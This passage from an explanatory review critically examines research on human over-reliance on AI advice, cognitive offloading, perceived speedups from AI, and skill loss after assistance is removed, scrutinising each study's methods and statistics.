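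Some cruder measures, such as the switch fraction, don't distinguish switches to a right answer from switches to a wrong one. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. On the 18 questions where either Tom or the AI was right, but not both, Tom switched 13 times, a switch fraction of 72 percent.

The two-answer measures also have a problem, because a score can rest on very few questions. Tom's self-reliance score depends on six, and if he had kept his correct first answer on one more, it would have risen from 0.33 to 0.50. Someone who knows little will have few correct first answers to keep, so the score is least reliable for the people an employer might worry about most.

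For accepting a wrong answer to count as over-reliance, the error must also be one that a person could catch. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI's errors are random and undetectable, the best policy is to follow it whenever it is more accurate than you are on average. Any wrong answers you accept under that policy are bad luck.

The biggest problem with this two-step procedure is that writing down an answer first may change what people do next. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used the procedure, but few people commit to an answer before they open a chatbot.

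### Puzzles with planted errors

Shaw and Nave let people consult a chatbot whenever they liked, without having to answer first. Across three experiments, nearly 1,400 people each tried seven short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

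A GPT-4o chatbot appeared beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 121 people in a laboratory worked without the chatbot and 238 had it available.

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

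Participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of the AI's right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones.

The second figure, about four out of five, covers only the puzzles on which people opened the chat. Across all the puzzles with a faulty chatbot, people consulted it and followed its wrong answer about 42 percent of the time. The planted error was also the mistake that people tend to make anyway, and those without a chatbot got 54 percent of the puzzles wrong. Since nobody answered before using the chatbot, the experiment can't show which individual mistakes it caused.

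Comparison with the group that had no chatbot gives a better estimate of the harm. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, from 45.8 percent without a chatbot to 31.5 percent. If it made a difference only when people opened it, the drop on those puzzles was about 27 points. So very roughly a third of the wrong answers people accepted replaced a right one, and in the other cases people would probably have been wrong anyway.

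Overall, people who had the chatbot answered about 51 percent of puzzles correctly, compared with 46 percent for those who worked alone, even though it was wrong half the time. As with Tom, the gains from good advice outweighed the losses from bad advice. This is weak evidence about the balance in ordinary use, where chatbots get such puzzles wrong much less often and their errors aren't limited to the answers people find most tempting.

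Confidence rose more than accuracy did. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it, and confidence wasn't significantly lower among people who happened to get more faulty answers. Those who said they trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers. People who did well on a two-minute reasoning test followed fewer wrong answers in the first experiment, but not in the second.

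Shaw and Nave classify each case in which someone opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong. Across the experiments, people accepted the wrong answer in 73 percent of these cases, which they count as cognitive surrender. In another 20 percent, people rejected it and answered correctly, which they count as offloading. In the remaining 7 percent, people rejected it but still answered incorrectly. These labels are too strong, because someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing is counted as surrendering, just like someone who never read it.

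### Deadlines, money and feedback

In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had unlimited time. Those with unlimited time followed 80 percent of the chatbot's right answers and 75 percent of its wrong ones. Those with the time limit followed 67 percent of the right answers and 72 percent of the wrong ones. The time limit did not significantly change how well people told right answers from wrong ones, perhaps because they could barely do so even with unlimited time.

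The third experiment tested whether payment and immediate feedback would make people more careful. Of 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When they opened the chat and its answer was wrong, they rejected it 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in the control group. They also followed right answers slightly more often (92 percent versus 88), so they hadn't just become more suspicious of every answer. This is good evidence that people can get better at telling right advice from wrong, although they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

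Whether the rewards and feedback made wrong advice less *harmful* is another matter. Each participant also solved one puzzle without the chatbot, which provides a baseline for each group:

| Correct answers | Control group | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Loss when the chatbot was wrong | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |

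Rewards and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general. Compared with working alone, a faulty chatbot lowered their accuracy more than it lowered the control group's, probably because they had more right answers to lose. This difference could easily be chance, since each person solved only one puzzle alone, but there is no sign that rewards and feedback made the drop smaller.

The researchers introduced the money and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which worked. If it was the feedback, most workplaces can't copy it. Maria doesn't find out seconds after typing 21 percent that the figure is wrong.

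### True or false, with the evidence on the screen

In *Eyes Can't Always Tell* (April 2026), Sun, Wei and colleagues used an eye tracker to study what people do with wrong AI advice. They showed 54 people factual claims with supporting evidence and asked whether each claim was true. Each person judged four claims without AI, four with correct AI advice and four with incorrect advice. The researchers made the incorrect advice by reversing the recommendation while keeping the length and format similar.

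| Average | No AI | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 77% | 82% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Self-rated mental load (1 to 7) | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |

Accuracy did not fall with incorrect advice or rise with correct advice. Because the questions were true-or-false, every wrong answer after incorrect advice matched the AI's answer and counted as over-reliance, but the over-reliance rate was only 18 percent. People also rejected correct advice 23 percent of the time.

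Several differences between the studies may explain why these people resisted wrong advice so much better than Shaw and Nave's participants. The evidence was right next to the claim, so checking took little work. The wrong answers weren't designed to be tempting. Participants also saw the advice whether or not they wanted help, while Shaw and Nave's follow rates cover only people who chose to ask. And after every claim with AI advice, Sun and colleagues asked participants whether they thought the AI was correct. After answering that question once, participants would expect it again and probably read the next piece of advice more critically.

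Advice of either kind made people more confident without making them significantly more accurate. Someone who compares the evidence with a second opinion may have good reason to feel surer, even if they reject the opinion, so the added confidence isn't necessarily overconfidence. But an employee's greater confidence after consulting an AI is weak evidence that the work has improved.

The eye movements are consistent with people checking bad advice. People made fewer fixations on the claim and evidence with correct advice than without AI. When the advice was incorrect, they looked at the evidence more than when it was correct and rated the mental load slightly higher (p = 0.04). Pupils were widest without AI, which matches the load ratings, but adding an advice panel also changes what is on the screen, which could also affect pupil size.

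To detect over-reliance from gaze, researchers would need to compare the cases in which people accepted wrong advice with those in which they rejected it. Sun and colleagues report averages over both. At an 18 percent acceptance rate, they would have had only about 39 accepted errors to analyze.

The researchers trained software to predict from eye movements whether a decision was right. Most of the models were right about 79 percent of the time, but so were the participants, so a program that labelled every decision "right" would have done as well. A better test is the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen right decision higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. For models trained on all three conditions, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.62. These results show that eye movements were at best a weak indicator of whether someone was making a mistake, although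 the researchers conclude that gaze carries "robust information" about correctness.

### When help is one more thing to watch

An assistant can add mental load even when its advice is good, because the user has to read the advice and fit it to the task. Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026), in *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, studied this with 13 people who played a computer rescue game. They moved through partly visible rooms, avoiding fires and looking for victims whose health declined with every step. Each person played for up to 15 minutes without help and twice with an AI coordinator. When a player pressed a key, the coordinator gave directions in a chat panel and the game showed the victims' health for five seconds.

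With the coordinator, players rescued more victims per step and earned more points, but they didn't save significantly more victims in total. Part of the benefit probably came from seeing the health figures, which were hidden without the coordinator. Players lost 20 points for picking up a victim who had already died, so seeing the figures could by itself have helped them avoid some of these penalties.

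Players' fixation time on the game fell by about 18 percentage points and their fixation time on the chat rose by about 9, assuming the published figures are shares of total fixation time. Their pupil size also varied more, which Oveisi and Manjunatha interpret as a sign of higher mental load or arousal from combining the written guidance with the map.

The shift in gaze shows that the coordinator gave players something else to attend to. The pupil result makes it plausible that this took effort, but it is weaker evidence. The study measured variation in pupil size, not average size, and looking between two panels of different brightness would also cause variation. The study doesn't report players' own ratings of effort, which might have helped settle the question.

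The researchers also describe novices as relying passively on the AI while experts kept verifying its advice. The "experts" were the participants who did better on two short tests of attention (tracking moving objects and finding a T among similar shapes), not experienced rescuers. They looked at the game more than the others did when the coordinator was available. But players have to look at the map to play, so this doesn't show that they were checking the advice. The researchers didn't include any deliberately wrong directions for players to catch, but they plan to do that next.

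### Writing has no answer key

Over-reliance is harder to define when someone uses AI to write an essay, because two good essays can reach opposite conclusions. Researchers can instead measure how closely a person's text resembles the AI's suggestions. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) calls this "adoption" and distinguishes it from over-reliance.

Their simplest measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. Suppose the AI suggests "Arrears rose sharply in winter" and Maria writes "Arrears rose in the winter months". The sentences share four words (arrears, rose, in, winter) out of seven, so the similarity is 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57.

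A second measure labels each word's part of speech and compares the labelled words. Welzel and Vincent treat it as a measure of structure, though it still depends heavily on shared vocabulary. A third uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the lists. The last compares the tone of sentences (positive, negative or neutral).

Forty-seven people recruited online read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years", about two old friends who have arranged to meet, and completed two writing tasks about it. One task was to analyse a character's decision, and those with AI saw a complete answer. The other was to rewrite the ending from the other friend's point of view, and those with AI saw only an outline. Each person had AI for only one of the tasks.

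Any two texts about the same story will resemble each other, so the researchers also compared the texts people wrote *without* AI against the suggestion they never saw. That comparison provides a baseline:

| Similarity to the AI's suggestion | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Structure | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |
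| Tone | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |

The baseline is the best part of the design because it shows how much similarity to expect without copying. People who had never seen the AI's suggestion scored 0.64 on average for similarity in meaning to it, so a teacher who found a score of 0.65 between a student's essay and a chatbot's could not conclude from that score alone that the student had copied.

With AI, the texts moved slightly closer to the suggestion. The effect came mainly from the analysis task, where the average share of words in common rose from 0.104 to 0.128. For two texts with 200 distinct words between them, that would mean about 26 shared words instead of 21. Welzel and Vincent call their tests exploratory and didn't correct for running several. With the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, only the difference in tone in the table above would remain statistically significant, but in the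 analysis task the differences in shared words, structure and tone all would.

People copied less from the outline than from the complete answer, but an outline contains few sentences to copy. The two formats also came with different tasks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the task. The result therefore doesn't establish that chatbots should offer outlines.

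Text similarity also misses the most important kind of influence. Someone can take the AI's whole argument and reword it, and the two texts would then share few words. Of the 37 people who said they had used the suggestion, 22 said it gave them direction, while only 10 mentioned its wording. Conversely, someone might copy a sentence word for word because they checked it and it was good.

Researchers could measure over-reliance in writing by planting a checkable falsehood in the AI's suggestion and counting the essays that repeat it. Welzel and Vincent may have planted one by accident. They reviewed the suggestions for accuracy, but the complete answer quotes a character as saying that twenty years can't "change the shape of a man's nose". In O. Henry's published story, the character says that twenty years can't change a nose "from a Roman to a pug". Unless participants read an adapted version,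 anyone who copied the AI's quotation accepted an error they could have caught by checking the story. The researchers could still count the essays that contain it.

### Asking people to think first

The best-known way to reduce over-reliance is to make people think before they see the AI's answer, or before they can accept it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such "cognitive forcing functions" in 2021. According to Welzel and Vincent, these reduced over-reliance, but methods that do so often make a system less usable and less satisfying. In their review, Raees and Papangelis also list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that helped, while explaining advice through examples and showing how uncertain the AI was had no clear effect.

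Explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people rejected wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 percent with one, but the difference was not significant. Explanations improved people's overall decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points but didn't measurably help them tell right advice from wrong.

Welzel and Vincent tried a gentler prompt, an editor with bars that show writers in real time how similar their text is to the AI's. Only four students tested it. One tried to lower the bars, while another noticed that they were low and decided to rely on the AI more. Both had become more aware of what they were borrowing. However, the easiest way to lower a similarity score is to swap in synonyms, which takes effort but no thought about whether the argument is right.

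A prompt that clearly reduces over-reliance may not improve decisions, because people who have committed to an answer may also cling to it when they are wrong. Suppose a prompt leads Tom to hold firm on four of his six right answers instead of two, which lowers his over-reliance rate from 70 to 50 percent. If he also corrects only seven of the 12 mistakes instead of nine, his score stays at 72.5 percent. Reporting only the over-reliance rate would make the prompt look successful.

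Prompts to think are also awkward to test with relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, because both measures require a first answer, and asking for one already prompts people to think. Researchers could instead randomly assign people to answer first, see the advice immediately or work without AI. They could then compare the groups' final scores separately on questions with right and wrong advice, and weight the differences by how often the AI is right or wrong in real use. A prompt would be useful if its weighted gain when the AI is wrong exceeded its weighted loss when the AI is right.

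## What people report about their own effort

Researchers can't easily plant wrong answers in people's real work as they can in a laboratory, so they have mostly asked people how they think when they use AI on the job. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), the best-known survey of this kind, covered 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three real uses, such as drafting an email or looking up a law. The researchers kept 936 of these examples after discarding vague and repeated ones.

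For each use of AI, people said whether they had done any critical thinking, yes or no. They also rated, from −2 ("much less effort") to +2 ("much more effort"), how much effort AI had saved or added in six mental activities: recalling facts, understanding them, applying them, breaking down a problem, combining ideas and evaluating the result.

Participants reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 uses, or 59 percent. That figure depends heavily on what they counted as critical thinking. The researchers had given them examples beforehand, including checking the tone of an AI-written email, so participants could have answered "yes" for a quick read-through.

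### Confidence in the AI and confidence in oneself

People were less likely to report critical thinking when they were confident the AI could do the task, and more likely when they were confident they could do it themselves. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking (a coefficient of −0.69), and each extra point of self-confidence with odds about 1.3 times as high (0.26).

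Suppose Maria has a 60 percent chance of reporting critical thinking on a task. On a similar task where she trusts the chatbot one point more, her predicted chance is about 43 percent. If she instead trusts herself one point more, it is about 66 percent.

One explanation is that confidence in the AI makes people careless. Another is that people trust AI most on easy tasks, which need little thought. One participant, who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, said critical thinking "didn't feel relevant" to such a simple job. Lee and colleagues accounted for whether people were creating something, finding information or getting advice, but not for how hard the task was or how serious a mistake would be. The association could therefore appear even if everyone checked as much as they should.

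### From doing the work to checking it

In their written answers, many people said their effort had shifted from gathering information to verifying what the AI gave them, and from solving problems themselves to fitting the AI's solutions into their work. One lawyer complained that AI makes up information that supports whatever point he is making, so he loses time checking it.

People said AI reduced the effort of evaluation, which includes quality checking, in 55 percent of the uses they rated and increased it in 16 percent. For the other five activities, they reported less effort in 69 to 79 percent of ratings and more effort in about 4 or 5 percent. Checking may have become a larger share of the work without people doing more of it.

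### "Atrophied and unprepared"

Journalists made much stronger claims than the survey did, in 404 Media's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Makes Human Cognition “Atrophied and Unprepared”* and Berger's (2025) *AI might already be warping our brains*. The phrase in 404 Media's headline comes from the survey paper's introduction, where Lee and colleagues summarise a 1983 essay by Lisanne Bainbridge. She argued that when machines handle the routine cases, workers lose the practice they need for the exceptions. The survey didn't test her argument.

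Lee and colleagues surveyed only AI users, surveyed them once and didn't test their critical thinking, so the results don't show that anyone lost skill. Someone who skips critical thinking on a meeting summary may still be capable of it. Al-Sibai's (2025) *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* and Live Science's *Using AI reduces your critical thinking skills, Microsoft study warns* also presented the survey as evidence of lost skill.

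The researchers state that their analysis "does not establish causation". They also noticed that some participants confused less effort in general with less effort spent on critical thinking. The journalists' worry also appears in the paper's conclusion, where the researchers warn that AI could reduce people's skill at solving problems independently. The survey can't show this either.

### What a correlation can establish

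Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, drew a similar connection between AI use and thinking. According to SBS Swiss Business School's *2024 Study on AI Tools in Society* (2025), the research involved surveys and interviews with 666 people. Those who used AI tools more often showed weaker critical thinking, especially if they were young, and offloading accounted for much of the link, as Dolan (2025) reported in *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading*. (The journal later published Gerlich's *Correction* (2025), which concerns an error in a table.)

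Age alone can produce a correlation like this. Suppose 100 younger people average 60 on a thinking test and 100 older people average 70, and using AI has no effect on anyone's score. If 80 of the younger people and 20 of the older ones use AI often, the frequent users will average 62 and the others 68. Researchers can adjust for age, but not for something they didn't measure, such as how much a person enjoys reading.

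Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, used a more elaborate model. They surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities about their trust in AI, their routine use of it and their habits of thought. Students who trusted AI more also used it more (a coefficient of 0.64), and those who used it more reported weaker habits:

| Habit | Coefficient for AI use |
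|---|---|
| Reflecting on their own understanding | −0.66 |
| Critical thinking | −0.41 |
| Needing to understand why something works | −0.21 |

A coefficient of −0.66 is a strong association. It means that a student whose AI use is one standard deviation above average would be expected to score 0.66 standard deviations below average on reflection. Students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers used AI more, so the model links those traits to weaker habits too.

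Choudhuri and colleagues assumed, based on theory, that trust affects AI use and that AI use affects habits. Their data can't confirm these causal directions. A dislike of reflecting may instead lead students to use AI. With two variables, the standardised coefficient is the same whichever is treated as the cause. The researchers also report "full mediation", meaning that trust was related to the habits almost entirely through AI use, but that result depends on the same assumed directions.

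The idea that people are thinking less in general also fits the data poorly. Critical thinking and the need to understand were almost unrelated (0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1), although the researchers treat both as parts of cognitive engagement. Three of the printed confidence intervals don't contain their own estimates. For the need to understand, the estimate is −0.21, but the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.34. Missing minus signs would explain two of the three errors.

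Researchers can still use models like these to identify who reports weak habits, and to check whether the association remains after adjusting for other things they measured. The results can also count against a theory. If heavy users had reported reflecting as much as everyone else, it would be hard to argue that AI use reduces reflection. But the association Choudhuri and colleagues found is equally compatible with AI changing students and with students choosing how to use AI.

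### The speedup illusion

Time is easier to check than critical thinking, because researchers can compare how long people expect a task to take with how long it actually takes. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, published by Yu, Cheng and colleagues in May 2026, reports an experiment with 1,237 American adults. It used 24 short tasks, half of them easy and half harder versions. For example, one easy task was to name one Olympic medallist, and the harder version was to name ten. Other tasks included summarising an article and explaining how to boil an egg.

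One sample of 401 people read the tasks and predicted how long each would take alone and with help, which was AI for some people and a highly intelligent person for others. Another sample of 836 did the tasks, either alone or with a GPT-4o chatbot on the page, while a hidden timer ran. The researchers excluded unacceptable answers, which made up 6.3 percent of those from people working alone and 4.0 percent of those from people with AI.

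| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Predicted time with AI, compared with alone | 68.5 seconds faster |
| Predicted time with a clever person's help, compared with alone | 17.1 seconds faster |
| Actual time alone, compared with the prediction | 2.5 seconds faster (not significant) |
| Actual time with AI, compared with the prediction | 57.8 seconds slower |

Combining these figures gives a real saving from AI of only about 8 seconds, and the researchers found no significant difference overall. AI did save about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. It saved a significant amount of time on just three of the 24 individual tasks: finding ten other words for "enjoy", summarising a long article and editing a long text.

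In the worst case, a logic puzzle, people predicted that AI would save more than two minutes, but those who had it took nearly two minutes longer. GPT-4o tended to give long answers full of symbols, and people spent most of their time trying to understand them. Across the tasks, the chatbot responded in under three seconds on average, so a faster model would hardly have reduced the time people spent, which went on writing requests and reading replies.

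People's predictions of how long they would take working alone were accurate only on average. They underestimated the time for information-processing tasks by 29 seconds and overestimated it for writing tasks by 24 seconds, and these errors partly cancelled out. Their predictions for working with AI were wrong in the same direction in all four task categories.

Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time. After each task, participants answered five questions from the NASA-TLX, and their average workload rating was 0.61 points lower with AI on a seven-point scale. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because nobody who used the AI estimated afterwards how long the task had taken. The people who predicted a large saving were also mostly different people from those who did the tasks. The "illusion" is therefore a mistaken prediction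 about time, and people who had just solved a logic puzzle with a chatbot may have known that it was slow.

The tasks also make AI look less useful than it often is. Each took less than five minutes, and the researchers assigned people to have AI whether or not it suited the task. Few people would normally use a chatbot to name one Olympic medallist, for example. The results are good evidence that people expect too much from AI on short tasks, but they don't show that people misjudge it on tasks that would take hours without it.

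### The METR trial

In an earlier trial in 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers work on real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster. When asked afterwards, they estimated that it had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had actually made them 19 percent slower, the figure Yu and colleagues cite.

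This is stronger evidence of an illusion, because the programmers who misjudged the direction of the effect had just spent hours doing the work with the tools themselves. However, there were only 16 of them, and they knew their projects unusually well, which left AI less to contribute.

The 19 percent slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't show how fast programmers are today. In February 2026 METR reported that newer data pointed towards a speedup. METR considered the new estimate unreliable because some programmers declined to take part if they had to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Both would tend to make AI look less helpful than it is. Even with better tools, people could still misjudge how much time they save.

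### Why an easier task may be good or bad news

If a chatbot makes work feel easier, it may have removed a distraction or done the thinking for the user. With this distinction in mind, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 39 studies in *Generative AI and cognitive load in education*, using cognitive load theory, which divides the mental work of learning into three parts. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material for that learner. Extraneous load comes from things like confusing instructions. Germane load is the effort that builds understanding.

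Suppose Tom is learning to structure a report on rent arrears. One chatbot rewrites the charity's muddled guidelines in plain English, and another writes the outline for him. The numbers here are invented, and treat the three loads as if they simply added up:

| | Intrinsic | Extraneous | Germane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Chatbot clarifies the guidelines | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
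| Chatbot writes the outline | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |

Tom would report the same drop in workload with either chatbot, and his rating would be accurate in both cases because the work was easier. But he would probably learn much less from the second chatbot.

Most of the studies can't separate these possibilities, because 22 of the 39 reported only an overall score. Eleven of those 22 found lower load with AI, five found no difference, two found higher load and four gave no clear comparison. Only 11 studies measured germane load, and only five of those reported how it differed with AI. Four found that it was higher. The fifth found that it was higher among students who relied on AI moderately than among those who relied on it very little or very heavily.

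Those four results suggest that AI can leave people with more attention for learning. But four studies are too few for a general conclusion, and Qian and colleagues didn't grade the quality of the research. Germane load is also usually self-rated, and students may feel they are thinking deeply while reading a fluent explanation they won't remember.

The NASA-TLX, which four of the 39 studies used, doesn't separate the three loads, and its average includes feelings such as stress. In the speedup experiment, the five questions covered how rushed, successful and insecure people felt as well as how hard they had worked, so some of the 0.61-point drop could be relief at having help. For the same reason, the NASA-TLX ratings that Burelli and colleagues collected from programmers couldn't show whether ChatGPT had replaced useful thinking.

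### Questionnaires about offloading itself

A newer approach is to ask people what they hand over. Chang (2026), in *Development and validation of the AI cognitive offloading scale*, wrote a 20-item questionnaire for Chinese college students and tested it on one sample of 665 and another of 1,123. It gives separate scores for three kinds of offloading:

- Memory offloading, such as searching old AI chats before trying to recall something.
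- Assistive offloading, such as having AI write a first draft and making only small changes.
- Thinking offloading, such as letting AI make the final choice between several options.

This adds detail that a workload rating lacks, since two students may both find an assignment easy even though one used AI to store references and the other let it choose the argument. Zhu and colleagues distinguish dependent from autonomous offloading by how people use the AI's answer, so researchers could combine the two questionnaires.

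Chang's three scores probably overlap a great deal. The published model implies correlations of about 0.75 to 0.84 between the kinds of offloading, so a student who scores high on one will usually score high on the others. Chang acknowledges that the study doesn't fully establish that the three are statistically distinct.

Some items also measure opinions instead of behaviour. Students rate whether they agree that moderate reliance on AI is an inevitable trend, and, in another item, that delegating complex work is a smart strategy. A student could agree with both without ever using a chatbot. Agreeing with any item counts as more offloading, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read also get higher scores.

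Students with higher total scores reported more dependence on AI (a correlation of 0.62) and somewhat less monitoring of their own learning (−0.23). Thinking offloading had almost no correlation with how much students enjoyed thinking (0.006). That is surprising if the score measures a habit of avoiding thought, though students who enjoy thinking may also like discussing decisions with a chatbot.

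The scale is consistent over time. When 99 students retook it a month later, their total scores correlated at 0.94 with their first scores. But people can be consistently wrong about their own habits, and Chang compared the answers only with other questionnaires. A better check would be to collect students' chat logs for a month, with their permission, and count how often those with high thinking-offloading scores asked the AI to decide something for them.

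## Performance after the AI is taken away

Taking the chatbot away and giving people a test shows what they can do without it, which questionnaires can't. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments that did this, with 1,222 people in total. In all three, people who had just used AI did worse on the test than people who had worked alone. The drop is probably real, but the experiments are much weaker evidence about its cause or how long it lasts.

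### Twelve fractions with help, three without

In the first experiment, 354 people solved 12 fraction problems, starting with single-step problems such as 3/5 + 1/4 and getting harder. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a panel beside the problems. The model already had the text of each problem and would give a complete answer to anyone who asked. Then the panel disappeared, and everyone did three more problems alone.

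The people who had used AI solved 57 percent of the final problems and skipped 20 percent. The control group solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent. (The control group's score was 73 percent in the April version of the paper and 74 percent in the October version. Liu and colleagues' project page still shows the older figure.)

Part of this 17-point gap probably arose because the researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 people with AI. Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but removing a quarter of one and 3 percent of the other undoes that. Someone who is bad at fractions is easy to spot when working alone but can look competent with GPT-5, so the control group probably lost many of its weakest members while the AI group kept its own.

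A rough calculation shows how much selection could matter. If the researchers had excluded the same share of both groups, they would have removed about 44 more people from the AI group, or 24 percent of those they analysed in that group. Suppose those 44 could solve only 30 percent of the final problems, and everyone else could solve 74 percent. The AI group would then average about 63 percent even if using AI had no effect, so selection would account for 11 points of the 17-point gap. It could account for the whole gap only if the 44 solved almost none of the problems.

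### The second experiment and its pretest

In the second experiment, 667 people solved three short fraction problems before anyone got AI, so the researchers could exclude people based on answers that AI couldn't have influenced. They also gave the control group a side panel with worked examples, and removed it when the other group lost GPT-5 so that both groups saw the screen change.

The gap shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

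| Experiment | People assigned | Solved after using AI | Solved by control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 354 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 667 | 71% | 77% | No significant difference | |
| Reading | 201 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second experiment gives the most trustworthy estimate for fractions because it was the largest and had the pretest. Its 6-point gap is small (0.19 standard deviations) but statistically significant (p = 0.02).

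The groups may still have lost different kinds of people. Across the three experiments, the paper counts 644 people with AI and 578 without. If each person had an even chance of getting AI, a split at least that lopsided would happen only about 6 percent of the time. Perhaps some people quit when they learned they would have to do the sums themselves. To check, Liu and colleagues compared only the people who had solved all three pretest problems, and found that those with AI solved 78 percent of the final problems and the others 85 percent (p = 0.03). So a shortage of weak solvers in the control group is unlikely to explain the result. The check can't rule out a shortage of people who are good at fractions but dislike doing them, and those are the people most likely to press "skip". (The paper's counts for this check also don't quite add up. Removing 173 of 318 control participants leaves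 145 people, but the paper reports 140.)

### Reading problems and the skip button

The third experiment used reading problems in the style of the SAT, an American university admissions test. Each problem had two short passages that disagreed, for instance about whether esports are sports, and a multiple-choice question about how one author would respond to the other. One group answered five problems with GPT-5 and the control group answered them without it, then both groups answered three more alone. Exclusions were similar in the two groups this time and left 168 people. The AI group solved 76 percent of the final three problems, compared with 89 percent for the control group (p = 0.007).

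Liu and colleagues measured persistence, the willingness to keep trying, by how often people skipped a problem. In the reading experiment, they also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passages that fast. The 85 people in the AI group skipped about 20 problems in total, and the 83 in the control group skipped two or three.

Skipping is a crude measure of persistence. Someone who tries for three minutes before skipping counts the same as someone who skips at once, and someone who types a random fraction doesn't count as giving up. The researchers could learn more from how long people spent on each problem before skipping it.

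The researchers also scored skipped problems as wrong, so lower persistence and worse performance are partly the same result. If the AI group had skipped as few reading problems as the control group, and had done as well on the extra ones as on those they attempted, they would have solved about 82 percent, and the gap would have been 7 points instead of 13. Skipping could therefore account for roughly half of the reading gap. It can't fully explain the gap in fractions, because in the second experiment the scores differed even though skipping didn't differ significantly.

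The evidence for lower persistence is mixed. One significant difference comes from the experiment with lopsided exclusions, another comes from about 20 skipped reading problems, and the largest experiment found no significant difference. Some press coverage was much more confident. Live Science treated skipping as a direct measure of motivation in its headline, *10 minutes is all it takes for AI assistance to erode your motivation*. Engadget's *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains* reported that AI made people "dependent" and led to "burnout", neither of which the researchers measured.

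### Asking for hints instead of answers

In the second experiment, 61 percent of the people with AI mainly asked it for answers. They did worst on the final problems, and worse than on their own pretest. People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. This suggests, but does not establish, that asking for hints protects people.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, explains why such comparisons can't establish this. Researchers randomly decided who had AI, but people decided for themselves how to use it, and stronger or more motivated people may prefer hints. Here is an invented case in which AI does exactly the same harm to everyone:

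| How people use AI | Share of group | Score if they had worked alone | Score after using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for answers | 61% | 73% | 67% |
| Ask for hints | 39% | 83% | 77% |
| Average | | 77% | 71% |

The averages match the real ones, and the people who ask for hints score the same as the real control group. But they would have scored 83 percent without AI, so it lowered their scores by six points too.

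The pretest helps a little because it let the researchers compare people who started at the same level. But three short problems measure ability only roughly and don't measure interest at all. The pretest problems also took one step each, while two of the three final problems took several, so a drop between them isn't necessarily a loss of skill. It would be better to compare the drop among people who asked for answers with the change in the control group.

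Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found a similar pattern with two board games, Connect Four and Othello. People solved one puzzle with a GPT-5.5 coach, which the researchers had given the best next move, and then solved related puzzles alone. Those who explained their thinking to the coach more often did better alone (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked for the solution more often did worse (−0.22). The second correlation accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in results. Participants chose how to use the AI, as did the programmers in a similar study of learning a new code library.

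To test whether hints protect people, researchers have to assign some participants an AI that gives only hints, as Bastani and colleagues did in a mathematics classroom. Until someone does the same with Liu's fraction problems, the 61 percent figure is best read as a description of how people use an AI when their use is unrestricted.

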